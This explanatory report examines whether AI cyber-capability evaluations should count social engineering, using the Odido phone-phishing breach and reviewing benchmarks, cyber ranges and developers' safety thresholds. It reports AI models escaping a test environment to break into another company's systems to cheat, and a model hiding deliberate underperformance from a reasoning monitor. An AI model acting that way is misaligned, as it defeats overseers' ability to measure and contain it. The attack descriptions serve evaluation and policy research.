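# Social engineering in cyber and physical intrusion, and whether it counts as an AI cyber capability

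## How intruders use people, and how AI cyber ability is assessed

Social engineering is the use of deception, pressure or inducement to get a person to give an intruder access, information or help. It is one of the two main ways into an organisation's computer systems. The other is technical exploitation, which means using a flaw in software or its configuration to get in or to move further once inside. AI developers and government institutes now test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, but most of their tests concern technical exploitation and include no people for the model to deceive. Whether that is a serious gap depends partly on how intrusions work.

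### The Odido breach

In early February 2026 a man phoned the customer service department of Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, and claimed to work in its IT department. The first attempt failed and Odido warned its staff about a possible scam, but another call succeeded a day later, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026).

IamExpat's *Odido breach* describes the successful call, which Dutch police reconstructed for a television appeal in September. The caller told an employee that he was fixing an urgent technical problem and needed the employee to log in to an internal system. The attackers controlled the login page, which was a copy, and captured the employee's username, password and two-factor code (a one-time number meant to stop anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone). Hart van Nederland's *Politie krijgt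 'zeer interessante informatie' over hack Odido* (2026) reported that, according to police, the man used so much of Odido's internal terminology that the employee believed he was a colleague.

Odido blocked the account within an hour. By then the attackers had downloaded the records of more than six million people, including addresses and bank account numbers. The Odido executive Tisha van Lammeren later said that no alarm went off during the download, and that Odido and an outside security firm examined the digital traces the same day and both concluded that nothing was missing. They learned otherwise two days later, according to NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people's data when hackers informed them* (2026), when the thieves got in touch. These were ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for not publishing it. The group wanted €1 million, Odido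 refused, and the group put the data online. (Accounts differ by a day on the timing. Van Lammeren dated the download to 5 February, the press report of the two calls puts the successful one on 6 February, and Odido gives both dates for the attack.)

A system in which one support login leads to millions of customer records is weak regardless of any phone call, so one gullible employee does not bear all the blame for the Odido breach. Nieuws.nl's *Stichting naar rechter met massaclaim om groot datalek Odido* (2026) reported in November that a foundation representing more than 500,000 people had taken the company to court, arguing that its IT security fell seriously short. The court has yet to decide.

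AI had no visible part in the deception. A voice expert who examined the recording for the police concluded that the voice was a real man's. The security journalist Zack Whittaker lists Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral as victims of similar calls in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (2026), and says the best hackers in this line of work do not use AI. The Odido case is therefore not evidence of what AI can do, though it does show how little a large theft may require once somebody inside cooperates.

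### The vocabulary

Phishing is sending a deceptive message to obtain credentials, a click or some other action. Most phishing goes to many people at once, but in spear phishing the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. Voice phishing is done by telephone, often by someone posing as IT support or as an employee locked out of an account. The Odido attackers combined a voice call with a phishing page, a common pairing because the call gives the victim a reason to trust the page.

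The caller was also pretexting, which means inventing a role and a situation that make a request seem legitimate. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company's annual analysis of security incidents, describes pretexting as building trust through made-up scenarios until the victim does something that compromises the organisation.

An insider is a person with legitimate access whom an intruder tricks, bribes, coerces or plants to get help. Many people use the word only for employees who act knowingly. The wider sense is more useful here because it includes the Odido employee, who meant no harm but whose login helped the attackers as much as a bribed colleague's would have.

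Whether social engineering counts as "cyber" depends partly on the classification used. Verizon sorts attackers' actions into seven categories, and Social is one of them, on the same level as Hacking and Malware. Under that scheme the Odido call counts as Social rather than Hacking, though it was plainly part of a breach. A classification built for counting incidents cannot settle what a test of an AI model should include, but it does explain some of the misunderstanding in debates about the question.

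### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. Their lists vary in length and wording, but most can be reduced to the five below. An intruder can use deception at every stage, although people think of it mainly as a way of getting in, which is how it was used at Odido.

| Stage | What the intruder wants | Where a person can be deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the organisation, its staff and its systems | Someone answers a harmless-sounding question and gives away names, jargon or procedures |
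| Initial access | A first way into the systems | An employee types credentials into a fake page, or lets a stranger into the building |
| Gaining privileges | An administrator's rights in place of an ordinary user's | A help desk resets a senior person's password for a caller who is someone else |
| Moving through the network | Other machines and accounts, nearer to the target | Staff trust a request because it comes from a colleague's real account |
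| Final effect | Stolen data, a halted system or a payment | A clerk approves a false transfer, or a technician accepts an innocent explanation for an alarm |

The middle rows matter for the later argument because an intruder who already controls an employee's account can impersonate that employee more convincingly than any outsider can. Messages from the account are genuine in every respect except who wrote them, so the recipient has less reason to be suspicious than the Odido employee had.

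Deception can also continue after the intruders have left. The Dutch police, in *Odido added to Checkyourhack*, warned customers that the stolen details would let a criminal pose convincingly as an Odido employee. The data theft that ended the first attack was in effect reconnaissance for attacks on the customers.

Criminals don't limit themselves to one method. The Odido intrusion involved a phone call, but investigators also link ShinyHunters to a theft of sensitive data on thousands of FBI employees. The FBI attributed that theft to a security flaw in an outside company's platform, according to Hart van Nederland's *Hoofdverdachte hackersgroep ShinyHunters opgepakt* (2026).

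### How testers measure cyber ability

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. The simplest kind in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string of characters from a target system. Each task is self-contained, and it is easy to score because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

Real intrusions require many steps in a workable order, so testers have also built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of tests, includes both kinds of test. In its ranges, a model must scan a network, exploit weaknesses, gain privileges and move from machine to machine. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of ranges, combines attacks on web applications with the work that follows a successful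 break-in.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses two ranges that come up often in this debate: a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In the corporate range, the model has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the activities involved as reconnaissance, exploitation, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product). The list does not mention any employees who might hand over credentials.

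Models have improved quickly on these ranges. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 corporate steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. AISI also found that raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which requires no special skill from the person running the model, improved results by up to 59%. A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

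The strongest models no longer fail these tests, so the tests cannot show that those models are harmless. Failure still matters for the many weaker models that companies release, some with few safeguards, and for any harder tests that follow.

A failing score also depends on what the testers let the model use. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm gave the 15th-place model an attack harness (software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools), that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Help from a cooperative employee might also improve a model's result.

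### From test scores to claims about safety

Governments and developers want to know both what a model can do alone and how much it improves what an attacker could do without it, which is called uplift. Uplift depends on the attacker. ShinyHunters already had a man who spoke good Dutch and knew how help desk staff talk, so a model that could make the same call would have given the group little except the ability to make more calls. The same model might make the attack possible for a criminal who speaks no Dutch. Whittaker allows for this when he writes that AI may yet make it easier for some would-be hackers to start.

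Developers use test results to decide how cautious to be. Many have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for more safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. To do that, the developer must show more than that it followed its own framework. It must also explain why staying below the chosen thresholds keeps the risk acceptable.

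One way to make the case is to claim inability, meaning that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried and no safeguards stopped it. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument. The developer first states a specific claim, such as that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with a thousand deaths is below one in ten million. It then identifies the abilities the model would need to cause that harm and offers evidence that the model lacks them. The sketch includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, which seems wise given Booz Allen's result. Buhl and colleagues say that the sketch is an illustration and might not be adequate even for near-term systems.

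Deception can be overlooked when the developer breaks the claim down. If the developer lists only technical abilities, every item on the list may have good evidence behind it while the overall claim is false, because the list omits another way to cause the harm.

### What a failed test shows

What would a developer learn about a model's cyber ability if the model stalled a third of the way through a simulated corporate network but could have made the Odido call?

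The result is useful because it shows that the model, with those tools and that budget, could not get from a foothold to the database by technical means. Help Net Security describes the ranges as tests of what happens after initial access, so someone could defend the design of the ranges by arguing that the testers have already given the model everything it would have gained from a phone call.

That defence only partly fits the Odido case, where the employee's login seems to have led almost directly to the data. "Then all the doors were open," a police spokesperson said on the September broadcast. The attackers needed some technical skill to copy the portal and to remove millions of records unnoticed, but nothing in the public account resembles a 32-step attack. A range that grants the first foothold also has no people for the model to deceive later in the attack.

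The answer also depends on who is attacking. In misuse, a human attacker already has a voice, a phone and perhaps accomplices, and needs the model only for whatever is missing. A model that fails the technical test may therefore still be dangerous when used by attackers who are good at computers but bad at talking to people, and a model that is bad at deception can be dangerous when used by someone who is good at it.

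A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the worry is that it might attack without being told to. Buhl and colleagues distinguish future systems that help users do harm from systems that act with growing independence and become hard to control. A misaligned model has no human partner to make up for its weaknesses, so it should be easier to defend a claim that it is unable to carry out an attack. But it may start from a better position than any criminal. A company that uses AI models at work gives them accounts and tasks, and its employees talk to them every day and mostly believe their answers. Such a model would not need to pose as a colleague, and if it could persuade an employee to help, that person could make up for its weaknesses.

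People draw three conclusions from this. Some think tests should measure technical skill, because attackers can already deceive people without AI but most are short of technical skill. Others consider social engineering a cyber capability, so they think a cyber test without people leaves out part of the attack. A third group thinks manipulation, meaning persuasion by deceptive or exploitative means, is a separate risk that needs its own tests, because a model could manipulate people for purposes unrelated to breaking into computers.

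## The view that technical skill is what matters

People who judge a model's cyber ability by its technical skill accept that intruders lie to help desks, but they argue that a model becomes dangerous when it supplies something attackers lack. Many criminals can send a deceptive email or make a phone call, but far fewer can find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained system.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the general argument that an impressive skill counts as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. The essay compares the route to a ladder. Each attacker already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or access, and the risk depends on which missing rungs the model can add. A model that writes good phishing emails doesn't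 add a missing rung for practised phishers, who can already write them.

### The bottleneck list

AI developers reason in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body that includes six of the largest developers, recommends "bottleneck assessments". Experts identify the steps that hold attackers back, and testers then check whether a model performs those steps significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use. The Forum lists five abilities as possible strong signs of danger:

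- planning attacks, which includes gathering information on particular targets
- discovering a zero-day exploit, meaning a way to use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about
- developing complex malware
- gaining privileges and moving through a system
- attacking a hardened (well-defended) target without human help

Social engineering is absent. Attack planning comes closest to it, because information about a target can go into a phishing message as easily as into a technical attack.

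In the same report, the Forum lists social engineering as one of six domains that cyber evaluations cover, and describes phishing simulations that test whether a model can persuade a victim to download a malicious attachment or reveal sensitive information. But it doesn't include the results among its strong signs that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum calls this consensus preliminary, and says it is unclear which combination of evidence should determine whether a model has crossed one.

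### The developers' thresholds

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks. Six of them are members of the Forum, which tabulated their cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The Forum included only thresholds on which it saw consensus, so the companies may have others.

| Company | What would call for more safeguards |
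|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example with new zero-days or complex malware |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; finding and exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |
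| Microsoft | Medium: partly automating tasks for low-skilled attackers, including simple phishing. High: real help with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: helping novices exploit major vulnerabilities, or experts defeat hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: doing the equivalent against many hardened critical systems, or with novel strategies, unaided |

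Most of these reflect a worry that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it could carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker.

Two companies, Microsoft and Meta, mention deception. Microsoft puts help with phishing and social engineering at its medium level, below the discovery of zero-days, which fits the view that deception is the lesser problem. Meta's scam threshold fits that view less well, because Meta lists it alongside its two technical thresholds and it covers economic damage that a model could cause without breaking into anything.

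None of the wording excludes deception, though. Meta's first threshold describes a fully patched corporate network that requires a second proof of identity at login. The Odido attackers got past a two-factor login by tricking an employee into typing the code. A model that did the same at a company matching Meta's description, and then took over the network, would arguably cross the threshold without exploiting any software flaw. Developers limit "cyber" to technical skill mainly through their choice of tests.

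OpenAI's entry in the table comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company was still applying the same Critical threshold in September 2026. Anthropic's entry is out of date. The company rewrote its policy eleven days after the Forum's report appeared, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber. Cyber offence now falls under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with a Californian transparency law. That framework sorts models into tiers of capability. The entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft show January's wording, which those companies may have changed since.

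### Is deception already cheap?

The first argument for leaving deception out of the thresholds is that a model that can deceive people adds little if unskilled attackers can already do so. ShinyHunters, for example, did not need AI to reach Odido's customer records. On this view, testers should put their effort into other capabilities.

This argument is convincing for gangs like ShinyHunters, but less so for the attackers the frameworks focus on most. According to the Forum, developers worry mainly about people with little skill, some of whom are as bad at deception as at hacking. Bulk phishing takes little effort, but the Odido call took preparation and good acting.

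The number of attackers also matters, because a model might add little to any one attacker's skill and still let many more people attack at once. The Forum raises the possibility that help to a whole population of novices might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, but leaves open how to count it.

Testers can measure whether a model improves deception. The Forum describes controlled trials in which one group works with a model and another with ordinary tools such as search engines. A developer that wants to claim its model adds nothing to social engineering could run such a trial. Without one, the claim relies on a plausible guess that deception takes attackers in general little effort, and nobody has measured what that particular model adds.

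If attackers can easily get an employee's login, a technical test should give the model one at the start, as assumed-breach tests do. A developer that doesn't test deception because it is too easy can't be reassured when a model without a login fails to get in, because a real attacker could easily get one.

### The skill needed after entry

Another argument is that severe harm depends on what an intruder can do once inside. OpenAI analyzed past incidents that caused severe harm and reports in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing and safeguards, that every one required three skills: discovering advanced exploits that work in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. If that is right, a model that lacks any of the three cannot cause such harm alone, however good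 it is at deceiving people over the phone.

The way OpenAI selected incidents weakens this evidence. It looked at severe harm that came through either of the two routes in its own High threshold: automating operations against fairly well-defended targets, or discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Incidents chosen that way were always likely to involve technical skill, and a theft like the one at Odido might not have been included.

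Holders of the technical view can reasonably reply that Odido lost customer records, while the frameworks are mostly about worse things, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. The Forum's suggested precedents for catastrophe are the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, malware that caused enormous damage in 2017. Both spread from machine to machine by themselves, and it is hard to see how phone calls alone could do that.

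A more recent case also supports this view. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its internal cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained privileges and moved across systems. These abilities are on the Forum's list, and no step in the account required deceiving anyone. However, the models started with a foothold, because OpenAI was running them on its own machines.

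The argument is weaker as a basis for declaring a model safe. OpenAI describes excellent results on its three kinds of technical test as necessary, though not sufficient, for a High rating, so one poor result keeps a model below High. Yet the High threshold also covers automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target, and an operation that begins with a stolen login and ends with a copied database may need no advanced exploit.

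OpenAI concedes in the same card that capture-the-flag tasks do not measure the ability to run a realistic campaign. It lists personas and phishing among the missing elements, and counts them among the capabilities that turn isolated exploits into large, resilient operations. So even a company that rates its models by technical skill regards deception as part of a serious attack.

### Tests that a computer can mark

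Convenience is another good reason to favour technical tests. A program can check whether a model retrieved a hidden string, and can do so thousands of times at little cost. The Forum points out that automatic grading lets developers measure models at scale and compare them over time. It let OpenAI show how quickly its models were improving. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Tracking deception in the same way would require new human volunteers for each model, and they would have to behave as they do at work.

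CSIS suggests a further reason to test technical skill often. AI training favours abilities that are easy to validate, such as coding, and cyber operations take place entirely online, so technical skill is quick to improve. But this does not make the risk from deception any smaller, and a developer that relies on tests that are easy to mark will be slow to notice changes in other abilities.

Automatic marking has problems too. The Forum warns that the solutions may have been in a model's training data, that scores stop being informative once most models do well, and that results are hard to compare because developers equip their models differently. A model might also fail on purpose, and a marking program that only checks for the right string can't distinguish this from inability. When OpenAI instructed its GPT-6 Astra model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and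 to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was nearly 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the company would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and a model could deliberately fail a phishing test just as easily.

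### Where the models stand

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In March it applied the corresponding safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.4 had High capability but could not rule it out, because the model had met every warning level on its tests. The model still failed four of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, including two that required it to get around a network's defences.

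Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber skill. In June 2026 it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was generally available and had safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. A later system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released by then. The supporting tests it cites, such as one that uses the Firefox browser, are technical.

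OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models stayed at High. They could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but OpenAI reported that they could not autonomously carry out attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. In August the company said it could no longer rule out Critical capability in its next model, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the rating means a suitably equipped Astra can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

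Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the material before, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days outside the test set. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it compromised both. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and at launch restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

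### After the models pass

Astra's tests included no people to deceive, but this did not affect its rating. Technical skill alone put the model in the top category, so a phishing test could not have raised the rating. The technical view is well supported here, because strong technical results are enough to justify strong safeguards.

A developer that blocks dangerous cyber requests also has to decide whether "cyber" includes social engineering. A filter designed to detect exploit code may let through a request for a convincing message from a fictitious IT department, unless the developer counts such messages as part of an attack.

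When a weaker model fails a technical test, the result is still some evidence of limited risk. But it does not support the broader claim that the model could not help anyone cause serious harm unless the developer also shows that the other parts of the attack were either already available to attackers or out of reach.

The Forum's list of bottlenecks also reflects only what attackers were short of in early 2026, and by its own logic, priorities should change when the shortages do. If models like Astra give ordinary criminals access to zero-days, intruders may need to deceive people less often because they can exploit software instead. But defenders are using the same kind of model to find and repair flaws, and if they do it faster than attackers can exploit them, employees may become the easier way in. Astra's results don't show which outcome is more likely. Its browser exploit ran only once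 the browser opened a particular file, and in a real intrusion, a common way to get a file opened is to deceive the user.

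## The view that social engineering is a cyber capability

People who count social engineering as a cyber capability argue that anyone assessing whether a model can break into an organisation has little reason to care how it gets in. Talking a help desk into resetting a password and exploiting a flaw in a server both give an intruder access, so a model that can do either can intrude. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a cybersecurity centre in Berkeley, takes roughly this position. It treats AI-assisted social engineering as a domain of cyber risk and uses phishing as its worked example of how to set a threshold.

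### How security specialists classify deception

Ordinary security practice supports this view. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour compiled from real incidents. The catalogue distinguishes tactics (what an attacker wants at a given point) from techniques (how the attacker gets it). The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

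The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has listed phishing under the tactic Initial Access since 2020. Its entry, *Phishing* (2020), defines every form of phishing as "electronically delivered social engineering". The same tactic includes exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application, so the catalogue treats deceptive emails and software exploits as two ways to gain initial access.

In April 2026 MITRE added a broader entry, *Social Engineering* (2026), with impersonation and email spoofing beneath it. It put the entry under Stealth, a tactic it had just created by splitting an older one, Defense Evasion. The placement makes sense because when a help desk employee resets a password for an impostor over the phone, the system records an ordinary reset by an authorised person, and there may be no malware or strange network traffic to notice.

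MITRE ATT&CK's examples of impersonation include criminals and spies. Two criminal groups, Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, deceived help desks to get into accounts. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, posed as an embassy employee and as a member of a think tank. MITRE also keeps a separate list of attack patterns, CAPEC, whose *Social Engineering* entry covers deception that gets an attacker into computer systems or buildings.

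VERIS, the scheme behind Verizon's annual breach report, lists Social as a category alongside Hacking, Malware, Misuse, Physical, Error and Environmental. Analysts can put one incident in several categories. At Odido, for example, the use of the stolen login would also fit the definition of Hacking in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology*, which covers any deliberate attempt to get into a system without authorisation. When the Center matched VERIS categories with ATT&CK techniques, it included Social, so its mapping treats deceiving an employee as part of a cyberattack. It left out Physical, which covers acts such as forcing a door, because physical attacks are outside ATT&CK's scope.

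These catalogues show that deception is part of cyberattacks, but they don't establish whether a model that is good at deception makes attacks worse. ATT&CK records what attackers do, however easy it is. It includes registering a domain name, for example, and nobody thinks a model is dangerous because it can do that.

AI developers often use ATT&CK in their threat models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A developer that plans its safety work around this catalogue of attack techniques but leaves the techniques aimed at people out of its tests should be able to explain why.

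### The easiest route

An intruder needs only one way in and will usually take the easiest. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model could get into a company through its software in 5% of attempts and through its help desk in 40%. If the two chances are independent, a model that tries both gets in 43% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.60). A test with no help desk would give a figure of 5%, which is correct for the software route but far too low for the model's overall chance of getting in.

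Leaving social engineering out of a cyber evaluation can only make a model look weaker than it is. If the model gets in through the software in 90% of attempts, adding a help desk it could deceive can't make it less dangerous. The omission therefore matters most when a developer wants to cite a low score as reassurance.

Deception can also supply a missing step partway through an attack, for instance when an exploit runs only after somebody opens a file. Another attack may begin with a successful phone call and then stall because the stolen account has too few rights. A model could fail a technical test and a separate phishing test, yet succeed at an attack that let it use both skills. Supporters of inclusion therefore have more reason to want cyber ranges to include people who can be deceived than to want a phishing score reported alongside the hacking score.

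Meta's framework shows how a test can leave out social engineering even when the stated risk could involve it. The framework's threshold for compromising a corporate network allows for deception. But in the version that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, the ability Meta associates with this outcome is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as well as a professional, which requires no deception.

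### What the tests contain

Researchers have worried about AI and social engineering for as long as they have tested models on hacking. *Language Agents as Hackers*, from 2023, mentions that AI agents might be adept at "complex social engineering", and then introduces a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Later benchmarks are much larger and more realistic, but mostly in their treatment of software.

Three benchmarks come up often. *Cybench* (Zhang, Ho and Liang, 2024) collects tasks from hacking competitions, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses known flaws in widely used software, and *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses critical flaws in web applications. The table compares these with AISI's corporate range and with a company network from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study that ran AI agents in simulated networks.

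| Test | What the model must do | What stands in for people |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering | Nothing in the task areas listed |
| CyberGym | Write an input that triggers a known flaw, for 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects | Nothing |
| CVE-Bench | Attack 40 vulnerable web applications and achieve any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table | A simulated victim, for one kind of attack |
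| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Take data from a protected database in 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones | Nothing in the activities listed |
| Company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Work through about 20 machines that an earlier intruder has already compromised | Passwords that someone reused or never changed |

Tests like CyberGym are attractive because they leave almost no room for argument about whether a model passed. In CyberGym, the model gets a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and writes an input meant to crash the program. The graders run that input on the flawed version and on the repaired one, and the model passes only if the input crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Wang, Shi and colleagues note that developers have used the benchmark in system cards for Claude, Kimi and GLM models, so its results inform public statements about how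 dangerous those models are.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026) extended the idea to finding, triggering and repairing 920 flaws. The benchmark's label, "end-to-end", refers to the life of a software flaw, which begins and ends at different points from an attack on an organisation.

CVE-Bench comes a little closer to involving people. Some of its applications are vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. For these, Zhu and colleagues simulate a victim, whose role is to provide a browser for the planted code to run in. The grading depends on technical results such as a changed database or a stolen file.

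Another of the eight goals is to log in as the site's administrator. A human intruder might try to get the password from the administrator, but the model is allowed to attack only the given websites. This restriction is sensible because it keeps a model under test from emailing strangers, but it also means that the score doesn't measure a common way of reaching that goal.

CVE-Bench scores have still risen quickly. Zhu and colleagues' best team of agents exploited 13% of the flaws when given a description of each flaw and five attempts at it. By February 2026, OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the original version, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). Auditors had meanwhile found faults in that version, and later versions changed the grading. The change that *CyberEvolver* describes in detail concerns which technical result counts as a success.

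The ranges are more like real intrusions, and they do include human error. In the company network from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers can exploit default passwords left on network equipment and passwords reused across several services. But this carelessness is built into the range, and the model can't cause more of it by talking to someone. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the model in AISI's range has Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and some other cyber tools.

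Leaving out phishing is sometimes reasonable. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models investigate a break-in, using ten ranges with scenarios chosen to resemble 372 real compromises of cloud servers. The intruders got in through weak settings, known flaws, a business application and a malicious software package, and none of the ten scenarios begins with phishing. Employees don't usually read their email on a cloud server, so this may accurately represent how intruders get into such servers, though it would poorly represent how they get into a company.

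The people who build and compare these benchmarks are usually careful about what the scores mean. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) covers many of the benchmarks, including ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks require a working exploit. It warns that together they do not estimate real-world risk, but it also uses them to give "cyber-capable" a practical meaning. This is convenient, but it means the tests determine the definition. Social engineering is then excluded partly because it is hard to score automatically, which has no bearing on whether intruders use it.

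### Two attempts to go further

Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a 2024 test suite, included a test of deception. One model played an attacker and tried, over several messages, to get a second model, the victim, to do something harmful, such as opening an attachment. Another model judged the attempts. Meta's researchers concluded that Llama 3 405B, their largest model at the time, could automate moderately persuasive spear phishing, much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could.

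This made it easy to include a conversation in a cyber test without deceiving real people. The obvious weakness is that a model playing an office worker doesn't face the pressure of a boss or a queue of other calls, and it may be more suspicious than a real employee or much less so. The scores can be used to compare attackers against the same simulated victim, but not to estimate how often they would succeed against real people.

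Social engineering is also harder to grade. Most cybersecurity tests check for one correct result. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks and list CyberSecEval as the only one that marks answers against a detailed rubric. Meta's next additions to CyberSecEval were about defence. AutoPatchBench tests whether models can repair flaws, and CyberSOCEval tests whether they can do a security analyst's work, such as interpreting malware and threat reports.

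Google DeepMind took a broader approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records of attacks, to identify seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing. They then looked for the stages that required the most resources from attackers and chose tests of the skills needed for those stages.

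The resulting benchmark had 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models. In each challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to retrieve a hidden string using no more than 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50, including both of the simplest and one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection, at 40%, and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

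Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the framework covers "every phase of the cyberattack chain". It does, but it doesn't cover every important technique within each phase. Phishing would belong to the delivery phase, where the attack reaches its target. Rodriguez and colleagues list techniques such as cross-site scripting and intercepting communications for that phase, but they don't list deceiving a person under any phase. Their paper still charts how far AI might reduce the cost of phishing, based on the model evaluations. They also recommend environments with simulated user behaviour, so the gap lies more in the tests they had available than in the framework's design.

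The same work has evidence on whether deception already takes few resources, as defenders of purely technical tests argue. Ten security experts at Google estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. On average, preparing the attack's tools and materials accounted for 36% of the estimated resources, reconnaissance for 19%, and delivery for only 8%. Someone could cite the delivery figure as proof that deceiving people is the easy part.

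But much of the work of deception happens before delivery. Rodriguez and colleagues count gathering information about the target as a bottleneck in phishing, and treat writing convincing emails and websites as part of preparing the attack. They also name "sophisticated social engineering", along with vulnerability research, among the stages that have kept attackers with few resources from carrying out complex attacks. Their estimates don't measure deception separately, so the 8% can't settle the dispute.

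### Refusing and being unable

Some developers address social engineering through refusals. The xAI framework that Jackson and colleagues reviewed in January 2026 relied on a "basic refusal policy" to prevent misuse in cybersecurity. xAI had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and planned to publish more.

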